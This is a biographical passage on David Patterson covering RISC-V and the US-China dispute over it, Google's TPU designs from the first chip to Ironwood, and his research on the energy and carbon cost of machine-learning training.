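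RISC-V has a base of about 50 instructions that should never change, so a compiler can rely on them in everything from a one-dollar sensor to a data centre. Designers can add standard extensions, for instance for multiplication, and companies can add private instructions to control their own special circuits.

Two other free RISC instruction sets existed, SPARC V8 and OpenRISC. Asanović and Patterson compared them with RISC-V on four requirements: an extensible base, compact code, very high-precision arithmetic, and addresses of up to 128 bits. Only RISC-V met all four. Asanović and Patterson had helped design RISC-V and chose the requirements themselves, and they admitted that setting aside their biases was hard. They also compared a 64-bit RISC-V processor with a 32-bit Arm one made in the same factory process. Excluding caches, the RISC-V processor took up about half the area (0.14 square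 millimetres against 0.27), and it did 10 percent more work per clock cycle on a standard test. Because they compared only one chip of each kind, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the instruction set and how much from the engineers.

RISC-V International reported that Arm published a rebuttal, "The Case for Licensed Instruction Sets". Technical superiority mattered little, and Asanović now thinks RISC-V succeeded because it was open. He says "the real innovation was the business model." Start-ups told him that a signed licence could take up to two years, whereas they could start using RISC-V the same afternoon. One small firm read the 2014 paper and moved a camera project to RISC-V in three weeks. The first workshop, in January 2015, drew people from 40 companies, and the RISC-V Foundation opened later that year.

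### His RISC-V posts, and the dispute over China

The foundation moved to Switzerland in March 2020 and became RISC-V International, to calm members who feared that politics would cut off their access. Patterson was vice-chair by about then. An early RISC-V International board list shows him representing Google, with Asanović as chairman. By May 2024 he represented the RIOS Laboratory instead. He had given up the vice-chairmanship by August 2024, when the board announced Stefan Wallentowitz of Munich University of Applied Sciences as vice-chair in *Introducing the Newly Elected RISC-V Board of Directors Officers and Members* (2024). In November 2026 Patterson was no longer on the board.

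RIOS (RISC-V International Open Source) is a non-profit laboratory at a Shenzhen institute that Berkeley runs jointly with Tsinghua University. In a November 2019 talk, Patterson (2019) gave it a five-year mission to bring the circuits that surround a RISC-V processor up to the state of the art, with designs good enough for industry and protected against patent lawsuits. It is unclear whether he still runs the laboratory. RIOS Lab's *David A. Patterson* called him director in June 2026, but his current Google biography omits the post, and another co-director, Zhangxi Tan, holds the laboratory's seat on the RISC-V board.

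In November 2023, 18 members of the US Congress asked the Commerce Department what it would do about China's use of RISC-V. American and allied governments can stop a Chinese firm from licensing an Arm or Intel design, but RISC-V requires no licence. The lawmakers' letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023) cited a report that China accounted for half of all RISC-V chips shipped in 2022. They suggested requiring Americans to get an export licence before working on RISC-V with Chinese partners. The department replied in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks and would take care not to harm US companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *US is reviewing risks of China's use of open-source RISC-V chip technology*.

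Senator Mark Warner raised the matter again in September 2025, complaining in a letter that Chinese firms held nearly half the seats on the RISC-V board (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). Two of them, Huawei and Phytium, were on the US list of companies that threaten national security. Both still had seats in November 2026, though by then only six of the 22 directors listed by RISC-V International came from organisations based in China, including RIOS.

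Warner conceded that US regulators have generally not applied export rules to open-source technology. A licence requirement could keep American engineers out of joint projects, but it couldn't withdraw a specification that anyone can already download. It would also affect the many American firms that use RISC-V. The lawmakers' argument about expertise is stronger, because Chinese companies can learn things that are not in the manual from American engineers in the working groups.

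Patterson, who directed a laboratory in Shenzhen while helping run the standards body, has said little in public about the dispute. He came closest in a speech reported by RIOS Lab, where he acknowledged that global cooperation was under pressure and said he hoped open source could bring the world together.

In 2014 he and Asanović wanted RISC-V to become the standard for all computing devices. It is far from that, although RISC-V International called it the world's third-largest instruction set in 2025. Its biggest successes are hidden from users. Nvidia shipped about a billion RISC-V cores in 2024 inside graphics chips, where they handle jobs such as power management and security. Users don't install software on these cores, so Nvidia could switch without facing the compatibility problem that kept RISC off the desktop. Phones, laptops and servers are harder because they need many compatible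 programs. RISC-V International approved a common profile for such machines, RVA23, in 2024. Companies with a seat on RISC-V International's board have not necessarily switched. Microsoft's director, for example, is in charge of its Arm-based cloud processor.

### Retirement and the Turing Award

Patterson retired from Berkeley in 2016, at 68. He told ACM (2016) that four of his six PhD students were about to graduate, that his latest five-year lab was ending, and that he wanted a recent PhD to have the job. He tentatively planned to revise textbooks, consult, travel and play soccer on Sundays. He joined Google as a distinguished engineer the same year, and in 2018 he was still dividing his time between Google and Berkeley.

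On 21 March 2018 the Association for Computing Machinery announced that Patterson and Hennessy would share the 2017 Turing Award. They received it for "a systematic, quantitative approach to the design and evaluation of computer architectures", according to the citation reproduced in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *David A. Patterson*. This phrase describes the method of their textbook as much as it describes any chip. They also won the 2022 Draper Prize, a leading engineering award, for RISC, and shared it with Steve Furber and Sophie Wilson, who designed the first Arm processor.

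In their Turing lecture, "A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture", Patterson and Hennessy argued that general-purpose processors were no longer speeding up as they used to, so most further gains would have to come from chips specialised for particular tasks. For decades manufacturers had doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's Law, and each smaller transistor had also used less power. The power savings ended first. Chip makers then put several processors on each chip, which Patterson described as a bad idea for software that the industry adopted because "there was nothing else." By 2018 Moore's Law was failing too. In an interview recorded by McLellan (2018), in *Dave Patterson on Becoming a Computer Scientist...and Going Directly to Happiness*, Patterson said friends at the chip maker TSMC had told him that the cost of a transistor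 had stopped falling.

This was good news for architects. They could no longer count on better transistors to improve performance, so their designs mattered more. Patterson had predicted a "new golden era" in the ACM interview two years earlier. He expected open instruction sets and better design software to make custom chips cheap enough for small teams, and said that manufacturing a small batch could cost hundreds of dollars per design. That price covers only manufacturing. A leading-edge chip still takes a large team and extensive testing, so the golden age has favoured companies with Google's resources more than his remark implied. His main example of a specialised chip in 2018 was one of Google's.

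### How the first TPU works

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights over many examples. Inference uses the trained network to produce answers, such as the text of a recorded sentence. Training usually needs high-precision fractional numbers, but 8-bit whole numbers are often good enough for inference, and multiplying them takes about a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply 16-bit fractional numbers.

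Google had considered special hardware since 2006 but had enough spare computers not to need it. In 2013 its engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centres. Google therefore quickly developed a chip for inference, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). It went into service in the company's data centres in 2015, 15 months after the project started and before Patterson arrived.

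The TPU paper has more than 70 authors and, according to its acknowledgements, all of them except Patterson had worked on the chip. He was one of the four who did most of the evaluation.

The chip is built around a grid of 256 by 256 small circuits, 65,536 in all, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It processes one layer of a network as follows:

1. The server sends an instruction, and the chip loads a block of 65,536 weights from its memory into the grid, one for each circuit.
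2. The layer's inputs flow in from the left. Each circuit multiplies the passing input by its own weight, adds the product to a partial sum from its neighbour and hands the sum on.
3. Finished sums leave the grid, 256 per clock cycle, and separate circuits apply the neuron's function to them.
4. The results go into a large store on the chip, ready to be the inputs of the next layer.

Engineers call this arrangement a systolic array, because data pulses through it like blood. It saves energy because a number passes through many circuits each time the chip reads it from the store. The grid performs two operations per circuit (a multiplication and an addition) in each of 700 million cycles a second:

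65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations a second

Control circuits take up only 2 percent of the TPU chip, compared with 6 percent of RISC I. But the TPU's designers place its instructions in the CISC tradition. There are about a dozen, and they take 10 to 20 cycles each on average. Patterson's old argument for simple instructions doesn't really apply here, because a single TPU instruction can set off thousands of cycles of useful arithmetic, so the time spent decoding it hardly matters.

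### What the 2017 paper measured

Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell processor and an Nvidia K80 graphics chip, or GPU, both of which Google was using in 2015. They tested six neural networks that stood for 95 percent of the TPU's work, two of each main type. Speeds are relative to the Intel chip:

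| Type of network | Share of TPU work | GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptrons (every neuron connected to the whole previous layer) | 61% | 2.5 and 0.3 | 41.0 and 18.5 |
| LSTMs (for sequences such as speech or text) | 29% | 0.4 and 1.2 | 3.5 and 1.2 |
| Convolutional networks (mostly for images) | 5% | 1.6 and 2.7 | 40.3 and 71.0 |
| Average, all six equal | | 1.1 | 14.5 |
| Average, weighted by use | | 1.9 | 29.2 |

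The paper's best-known claim, that the TPU was 15 to 30 times faster, comes from the last two rows. Against the GPU alone, the averages are 13 and 15. The variation between workloads matters more than either average, since one LSTM ran barely faster on the TPU than on the Intel chip.

The GPU did badly partly because Google's users needed quick answers. A GPU is most efficient when it handles many requests together, but for one of the networks Google required 99 percent of answers within 7 milliseconds. Under that limit the GPU reached 37 percent of its top speed and the TPU 80 percent. On the TPU, four of the six networks were stalled much of the time while weights arrived from memory, and the chip averaged 21 trillion operations a second, less than a quarter of its peak. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the GPU's faster type of memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed.

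The other well-known result, that the TPU did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt, leaves out the power used by the chip's host server. With the server included, the advantage is 17 to 34 times over the Intel chip and 14 to 16 times over the GPU. The Intel chip ran the networks in floating-point arithmetic, though 8-bit arithmetic made the one network tested that way about 3.5 times faster. If all six had gained as much, the TPU's advantage per watt, without the server, would have been 12 to 24 times. Google's engineers published this adjusted figure themselves. Even the lowest of these figures is more than tenfold, a gap rare between commercial chips of the same age, and it supports the Turing lecture's argument for specialised hardware.

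### From TPU v2 to Ironwood

The second TPU, in 2017, could also train networks, and Google linked 256 of them into a supercomputer. Patterson has co-written papers on several later generations. The most recent is by Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, and he is one of its four authors. It covers five generations:

| Generation | Year | Peak 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Main memory (GiB) | TPUs per supercomputer | Peak performance per watt (v2 = 1) |
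|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 46 | 16 | 256 | 1 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | 32 | 1,024 | 1.8 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | 32 | 4,096 | 4.9 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 96 | 8,960 | 5.2 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 192 | 9,216 | 29.3 |

Google's headline figures for Ironwood over TPU v2 are a 100-fold gain in performance per TPU and a 30-fold gain in performance per watt. Both count 8-bit operations on Ironwood but 16-bit operations on TPU v2, which had no 8-bit mode. With 16-bit operations on both chips, the gains are about 50-fold and 15-fold. Using fewer bits is a real saving if a network trains just as well with them, but it is not the same as building a faster circuit. The per-watt figures also divide theoretical peak performance by the chip's rated power. Patterson has recommended measuring real workloads instead, as the paper acknowledges.

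The TPU's basic design has changed surprisingly little, even though neural networks have changed. When Google began making its own chips, sceptics warned that networks would change faster than anyone could design hardware for them. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, was new in 2017 and made up 74 percent of the work on Google's training TPUs by 2026. But transformers, like earlier networks, consist largely of matrix multiplications, which suited the grids already on the chip. Ironwood still has two large cores per TPU, as v2 did, with more and bigger grids and faster memory.

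Reliability became harder to maintain as the machines grew, because one failure can interrupt a training job that occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Since TPU v4, Google has wired the chips in blocks of 64 and connected the blocks through switches whose tiny movable mirrors can steer light signals around a broken block. An Ironwood machine has 144 blocks, so it can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and still have 16 blocks in reserve. When Google trained its Gemini 2.5 model on several TPU v5p machines, 93 percent of the running time went into useful progress.

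### Present posts

Google Research's *Dave Patterson* now lists him as a Google Fellow, a promotion from distinguished engineer. He appears to still work at Google, although the page's wording that he worked there "for one decade" could suggest otherwise. The page lists the fellowship as a current post, and the Ironwood paper of June 2026 gives Google as his employer.

He has also chaired the board of the Laude Institute since 2025. Andy Konwinski, a former Berkeley PhD student who co-founded the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, started the institute to help AI research move from university labs into use. Konwinski and Patterson had already co-written *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), which was inspired by an earlier paper they wrote together at Berkeley. Their co-authors on the 2024 paper included Hennessy, by then chairman of Google's parent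 company Alphabet, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court.

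## How he came to write on the energy cost of machine learning, 2019 to 2026

In June 2019 Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, published *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, which estimated the carbon emissions from developing language software. They ran several neural networks for up to a day each, measured the power their processors drew, and scaled up using the training times that the networks' developers had reported. They gave the results in CO2e (carbon dioxide equivalent), which expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect.

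"Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" gave its largest emissions estimate, 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent, for a neural architecture search at Google. The search, in which a computer tried thousands of network designs, had produced the Evolved Transformer, a more efficient version of the transformer. The estimate for training one large transformer without such a search was 192 pounds, less than a three-thousandth as much.

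The press mistook the large figure for the emissions from training one model. New Scientist's *Creating an AI can be five times worse for the planet than a car* (2019) gave 284 tonnes as the footprint of "training a single AI", and MIT Technology Review ran a similar headline about the lifetime emissions of five cars. The mistake was easy to make because Strubell and colleagues' summary table listed the search under the heading "Training one model (GPU)".

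### How Patterson took up the subject

In *How we're minimizing AI's carbon footprint* (Patterson, 2021), a post on Google's blog, Patterson wrote that he had joined the company to help research how to make computers for AI as efficient as possible. In 2020 Google set a goal of running on carbon-free energy around the clock by 2030. Machine learning systems were growing quickly at the same time, and he wanted to know what their environmental impact would be. He also recalled visiting Google in 2002 for the textbook, after which he and Hennessy wrote that reducing the power each server used was "a major opportunity for the future."

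Years later, on the blog of SIGARCH, the ACM's computer architecture group, he quoted a colleague's advice "at the start of my journey" that energy is physics but emissions is accounting. An early abstract of his 2022 paper *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Level Out and Then Reduce*, which Google lists under Liang, So and colleagues, mentions other researchers' concerns about emissions as the inspiration. None of these accounts explains who proposed the first study or when it began.

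Google was then in a public dispute over related research. Fortune (2020) reported that Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, left in December 2020 after the company asked her to withdraw a paper she had co-written on the ethics of large language models. According to VentureBeat, Google fired her, which she calls retaliation. The paper drew on Strubell's estimate. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had complained in an email that Gebru and her co-authors disregarded advances that made training more efficient.

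Four months later Dean co-authored Patterson's first carbon paper. Kahn (2021) pointed out the connection in *A.I.'s carbon footprint is big, but easy to reduce, Google researchers say*. The timing suggests why the subject mattered to Google, but it is not evidence of Patterson's own motive, and he has not named the dispute as a motive in these accounts.

### The 2021 paper and its formula

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, calculated the footprint of five large language networks. Four were Google's and the fifth was OpenAI's GPT-3. The nine authors, from Google and Berkeley, thanked Strubell for suggesting that they include these networks. Their method needs only two lines:

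energy in kWh = hours × number of processors × watts per processor × PUE / 1,000

CO2e in kg = energy in kWh × kg of CO2e per kWh

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1.10 means cooling and other overheads add 10 percent to the computers' energy use.

For GPT-3, Patterson and colleagues assumed 10,000 Nvidia graphics chips running for 14.8 days, or about 355 hours, at 330 watts each, with a PUE of 1.10:

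355.2 × 10,000 × 330 × 1.10 / 1,000 ≈ 1,289,000 kWh

With the unrounded training time, the result is 1,287 MWh. At the US average of 0.429 kg of CO2e per kWh, that is 552 tonnes, roughly what a passenger jet emits on three return flights between San Francisco and New York.

OpenAI supplied the power, the PUE and the speed at which the chips worked. The number of chips came from an Nvidia press release, but an error there would not change the energy figure, since a tenth as many chips would have needed ten times as long. The carbon intensity is the least certain of these inputs. Patterson and colleagues used the national average for Microsoft's data centre, so the 552 tonnes could be well off even if the energy figure is right.

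The five networks compare as follows:

| Network | Share active for each piece of text | Energy (MWh) | CO2e from the grid (tonnes) | CO2e after local clean-energy purchases (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 100% | 86 | 47 | 47 |
| Meena | 100% | 232 | 96 | 96 |
| GShard-600B | 0.25% | 24 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch Transformer | 0.10% | 179 | 72 | 59 |
| GPT-3 | 100% | 1,287 | 552 | 552 |

GShard has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but took about a fiftieth of the energy to train. It is a sparse network, meaning each piece of text passes through only a small part of it. The comparison somewhat overstates GShard's advantage, because GShard only translates, while GPT-3 handles many kinds of task.

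The effect of location on emissions surprised the group most. Electricity at Google's Taiwan data centre, where T5 ran, produced 0.545 kg of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.201 kg from the grid in North Carolina, where GShard ran. "Location made such a big difference," Patterson told Kahn. Some Google colleagues who read early drafts moved a large training job to a cleaner site.

The paper also compares the chips' specifications with their measured performance, a comparison that would fit in his textbook. By their specifications, Nvidia's V100 did 1.5 times as much work per watt as Google's TPU v3. In measurements on these networks, the TPU did twice as much work per watt as the V100, although the two chips were running different networks.

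### Why the 2019 estimate was 88 times too high

Strubell and colleagues had not run Google's search, so they based their estimate on its published length, 979 million training steps, and assumed that each step trained a full-sized network on eight graphics chips. Google's researchers had used a small stand-in task, with a smaller transformer that reduced the work per step by a factor of 2.3 and an eighth as much text per step. These two differences made the estimate 18.7 times too high. Correcting for them alone, with the same chips in an average American data centre, lowers it from 284 tonnes to 15.2.

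The hardware and data centre accounted for another factor of about five. Google's TPUs needed 3.3 times less energy for the search than the graphics chips would have, and the data centre in Georgia had a PUE of 1.10 instead of the 1.58 that Strubell and colleagues had assumed. Its electricity was about as dirty as the US average, so the location did not reduce emissions further. The final figures were 7.5 MWh of energy and 3.2 tonnes of emissions.

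Patterson and colleagues conceded that the details were scattered through the paper on the search, which some of them had written. Google bears more of the responsibility than this concession suggests. Strubell and colleagues had calculated that the search would take 32,623 hours on a TPU, almost exactly what Google later confirmed, but they left the carbon column for that row blank because the TPU's power consumption was not public. With the 208 watts that Google measured later, and their own US averages for everything else, they would have arrived at about 4.6 tonnes.

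A search also only has to be run once. Google reused the Evolved Transformer in its chatbot Meena, and Patterson and colleagues estimate that this saved 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

### Four choices and a forecast

By 2021 other researchers had based predictions on the 2019 figure. One group calculated that training a sufficiently accurate image-recognition network would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. "The answers are grim," they wrote. Patterson (2022) included that passage near the start of his slides, *Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning*.

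Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, replied that such extrapolations ignore how fast the technology improves. They identified four choices that determine the footprint of a training run: the model, the machine, the data centre and its location. (They called the third "mechanization" and the fourth "map", to get four Ms.) Their main example compares a transformer trained in 2017 on a 2016 graphics chip, in an average data centre, with an equally accurate network in 2021:

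| Choice | Change | Gain | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Transformer to Primer, a later product of architecture search | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Machine | P100 graphics chip to TPU v4 | 13.7 | 57 |
| Data centre | Average PUE to Google's | 1.4 | 83 |
| Location | Average electricity to a low-carbon site | 9.0 | 747 |

The first three choices cut energy use 83-fold, and the fourth brings the cut in emissions to 747-fold. The starting point was poor, since Nvidia had designed the P100 for graphics and a much better chip for machine learning came out in 2017. The comparison also holds accuracy constant, whereas developers have mostly used efficiency gains to train larger networks. GLaM, a sparse Google network that outperformed GPT-3, is a more realistic example. Training it took 456 MWh and emitted 40 tonnes, about a fourteenth of GPT-3's emissions. The energy saving was 2.8-fold, so most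 of the cut in emissions came from training it in Oklahoma.

The paper's most valuable new figure was machine learning's share of Google's total energy use. Patterson and colleagues measured all machine learning at the company, including research and failed experiments, during one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Each time it used between 10 and 15 percent of Google's energy, with about three-fifths of that going to inference and two-fifths to training. They called the trend "fairly boring", but even a steady share would still mean growing use, because Google's total rose from 12.2 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2019 to 15.4 in 2020. Machine learning's share could also have risen by half, from 10 to 15 percent, and stayed within the reported range.

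From this they predicted that the total carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink before 2030 if everyone in the field adopted the four practices. The paper's title leaves out that condition. Strubell praises the paper's measurements and often cites them, but considers the title's claim unsupported.

### What the figures leave out

Most of the authors worked for Google and used data that outsiders cannot check. In the same comments, Strubell accepts that their figure for the search is "technically more correct" than the 2019 one, but says this is mainly because they had proprietary information. Patterson and colleagues drew a similar lesson and urged developers to publish the energy use and emissions of their own training runs. That would help with individual networks but would not let anyone verify the 10 to 15 percent, which rests on Google's internal monitoring.

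Their figures for single networks also cover only the final training run. Patterson acknowledged this in The Next Platform's *What We're Getting Wrong About Efficient AI Training at Scale*, but argued that networks 10 to 100 times larger would still account for only a minor part of Google's energy use. The company-wide measurement answers this objection better because it includes the preliminary runs.

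A bigger omission was the manufacture of chips, servers and buildings. In 2022 Patterson and his colleagues suspected that, for information technology as a whole, making the equipment was a bigger climate problem than running machine learning. He and six Google colleagues then published a life-cycle study of TPUs in 2025, which he described in his post for SIGARCH. They found that 70 to 90 percent of an AI machine's lifetime emissions come from running it. The two statements are compatible because the first covered every phone and PC in the world, and a TPU is used far more heavily than those are.

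The result contradicted a 2021 paper by other researchers, who had concluded from company reports that most of a cloud company's emissions come from construction and manufacturing. Patterson attributes the disagreement mainly to accounting. In their reports, companies typically count the emissions from making a server all at once, while a life-cycle study spreads them over the years the server runs. Many companies also deduct clean-energy purchases from their operating emissions, which makes manufacturing's share look larger.

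### Deducting clean energy

These deductions affect Patterson's own papers too. Under the usual rules, a company can offset electricity it uses in Georgia in July with clean energy generated in Montana in November. It can also buy the certificates for that energy without buying the energy itself. By Patterson's figures, certificates bought this way covered 58 percent of Amazon's energy in 2023 and 53 percent of Microsoft's. He compares the result to the false fronts on a film set.

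He prefers Google's "24/7" method, which only counts clean energy bought for the same grid in the same hour. The choice of method makes a large difference to Google's emissions per megawatt-hour in 2023:

| Accounting method | kg of CO2e per MWh |
|---|---|
| Local grid, no purchases deducted | 366 |
| 24/7 method | 212 |
| Usual rules, purchases matched over a year | 135 |

In 2021 Patterson and colleagues wrote that the remaining carbon impact of training at Google was "zero even today", because the company bought as much renewable energy each year as it used. The impact was clearly not zero by the stricter method he now recommends.

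The 747-fold example also depends on purchases, although it uses the 24/7 method. In Iowa, the cleanest of Google's US sites in 2020 by that measure, deducting Google's wind power reduced emissions from 0.478 to 0.080 kg per kWh. The local grid was slightly dirtier than the national average, so without the deduction, moving to Iowa would not have cut emissions and the improvement would have stayed at about 83-fold.

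Reviewers of the 2021 draft also worried that sending a job to a clean data centre just pushes other work to a dirty one. Patterson and colleagues replied that data centres have idle capacity, that cloud companies can expand at clean sites, and that Google's long-term contracts pay for new wind and solar farms. This is a good answer as long as clean power is added as fast as demand grows.

### Efficiency against growth

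Bashir, Irwin and colleagues argued in *Sustainable Computing* (2022) that computing is already highly optimised, so demand will probably outgrow further efficiency improvements at some point. Patterson and colleagues had raised a similar concern in a 2021 footnote, that cheaper training might lead more people to train networks and so increase energy use. They considered this "a better risk" than staying inefficient. In 2022 they added that budgets limit how much anyone can spend on computing.

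Budgets have grown a great deal, as Google's TPUs show. Between TPU v2 and Ironwood, the speed of each chip and the number of chips per machine grew much faster than performance per watt, so the combined rated power of the chips in the largest machine rose more than 100-fold.

According to Goldman (2024), Google reported that its data-centre emissions rose 13 percent in 2023 and cited the "AI transition". Dean told her that this put too much of the blame on AI. The emissions figures in Patterson's SIGARCH post imply that Google used about 25 TWh of electricity that year, twice as much as in 2019. If machine learning still used the same share of that electricity, its energy use had doubled too, and its emissions could have stayed level only if emissions per kilowatt-hour had halved.

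The outlook for the industry has also changed since 2022, when Patterson and colleagues were reassured by a finding that the world's data centres used only 6 percent more energy in 2018 than in 2010. The International Energy Agency now expects their electricity demand to rise from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh by 2030, according to *Green Computing (Carbon-Aware Scheduling, PUE, Sustainable Systems)*, an online engineering guide.

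None of this strictly refutes the forecast, which covers only the carbon from training, has until 2030 to come true, and assumes that everyone follows the four practices. Totals for whole companies or for all data centres also don't show how much comes from training. But the 2022 paper's broader reassurance that machine learning's energy use was not "skyrocketing" now looks doubtful. Carbon from training could level off as predicted while the energy used to run finished networks keeps rising.

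Patterson's later work has given more attention to machine learning on phones, including a 2024 study that compared it with machine learning in the cloud. His group's early estimates for phones were unreliable. In a preprint of their 2022 paper, Patterson and colleagues estimated that the world's mobile phones used about 8 TWh a year, but they raised the estimate to between 40 and 58 TWh in the published version. They also lowered the share they allowed for machine learning from at most 5 percent to 1.5 percent, so their upper limit for machine learning on phones rose only from 0.4 TWh to between 0.6 and 0.9 TWh. In both versions, Google's servers alone used several times as much.

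He was also third of 12 authors on *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of the energy used to answer prompts to Google's Gemini assistant. In May 2025 he gave a talk for Google for Developers, *Turing winner David Patterson*, where he gave tongue-in-cheek advice on how to make AI's carbon footprint worse before explaining how to improve it. The talk's reading list still included the 2022 forecast.
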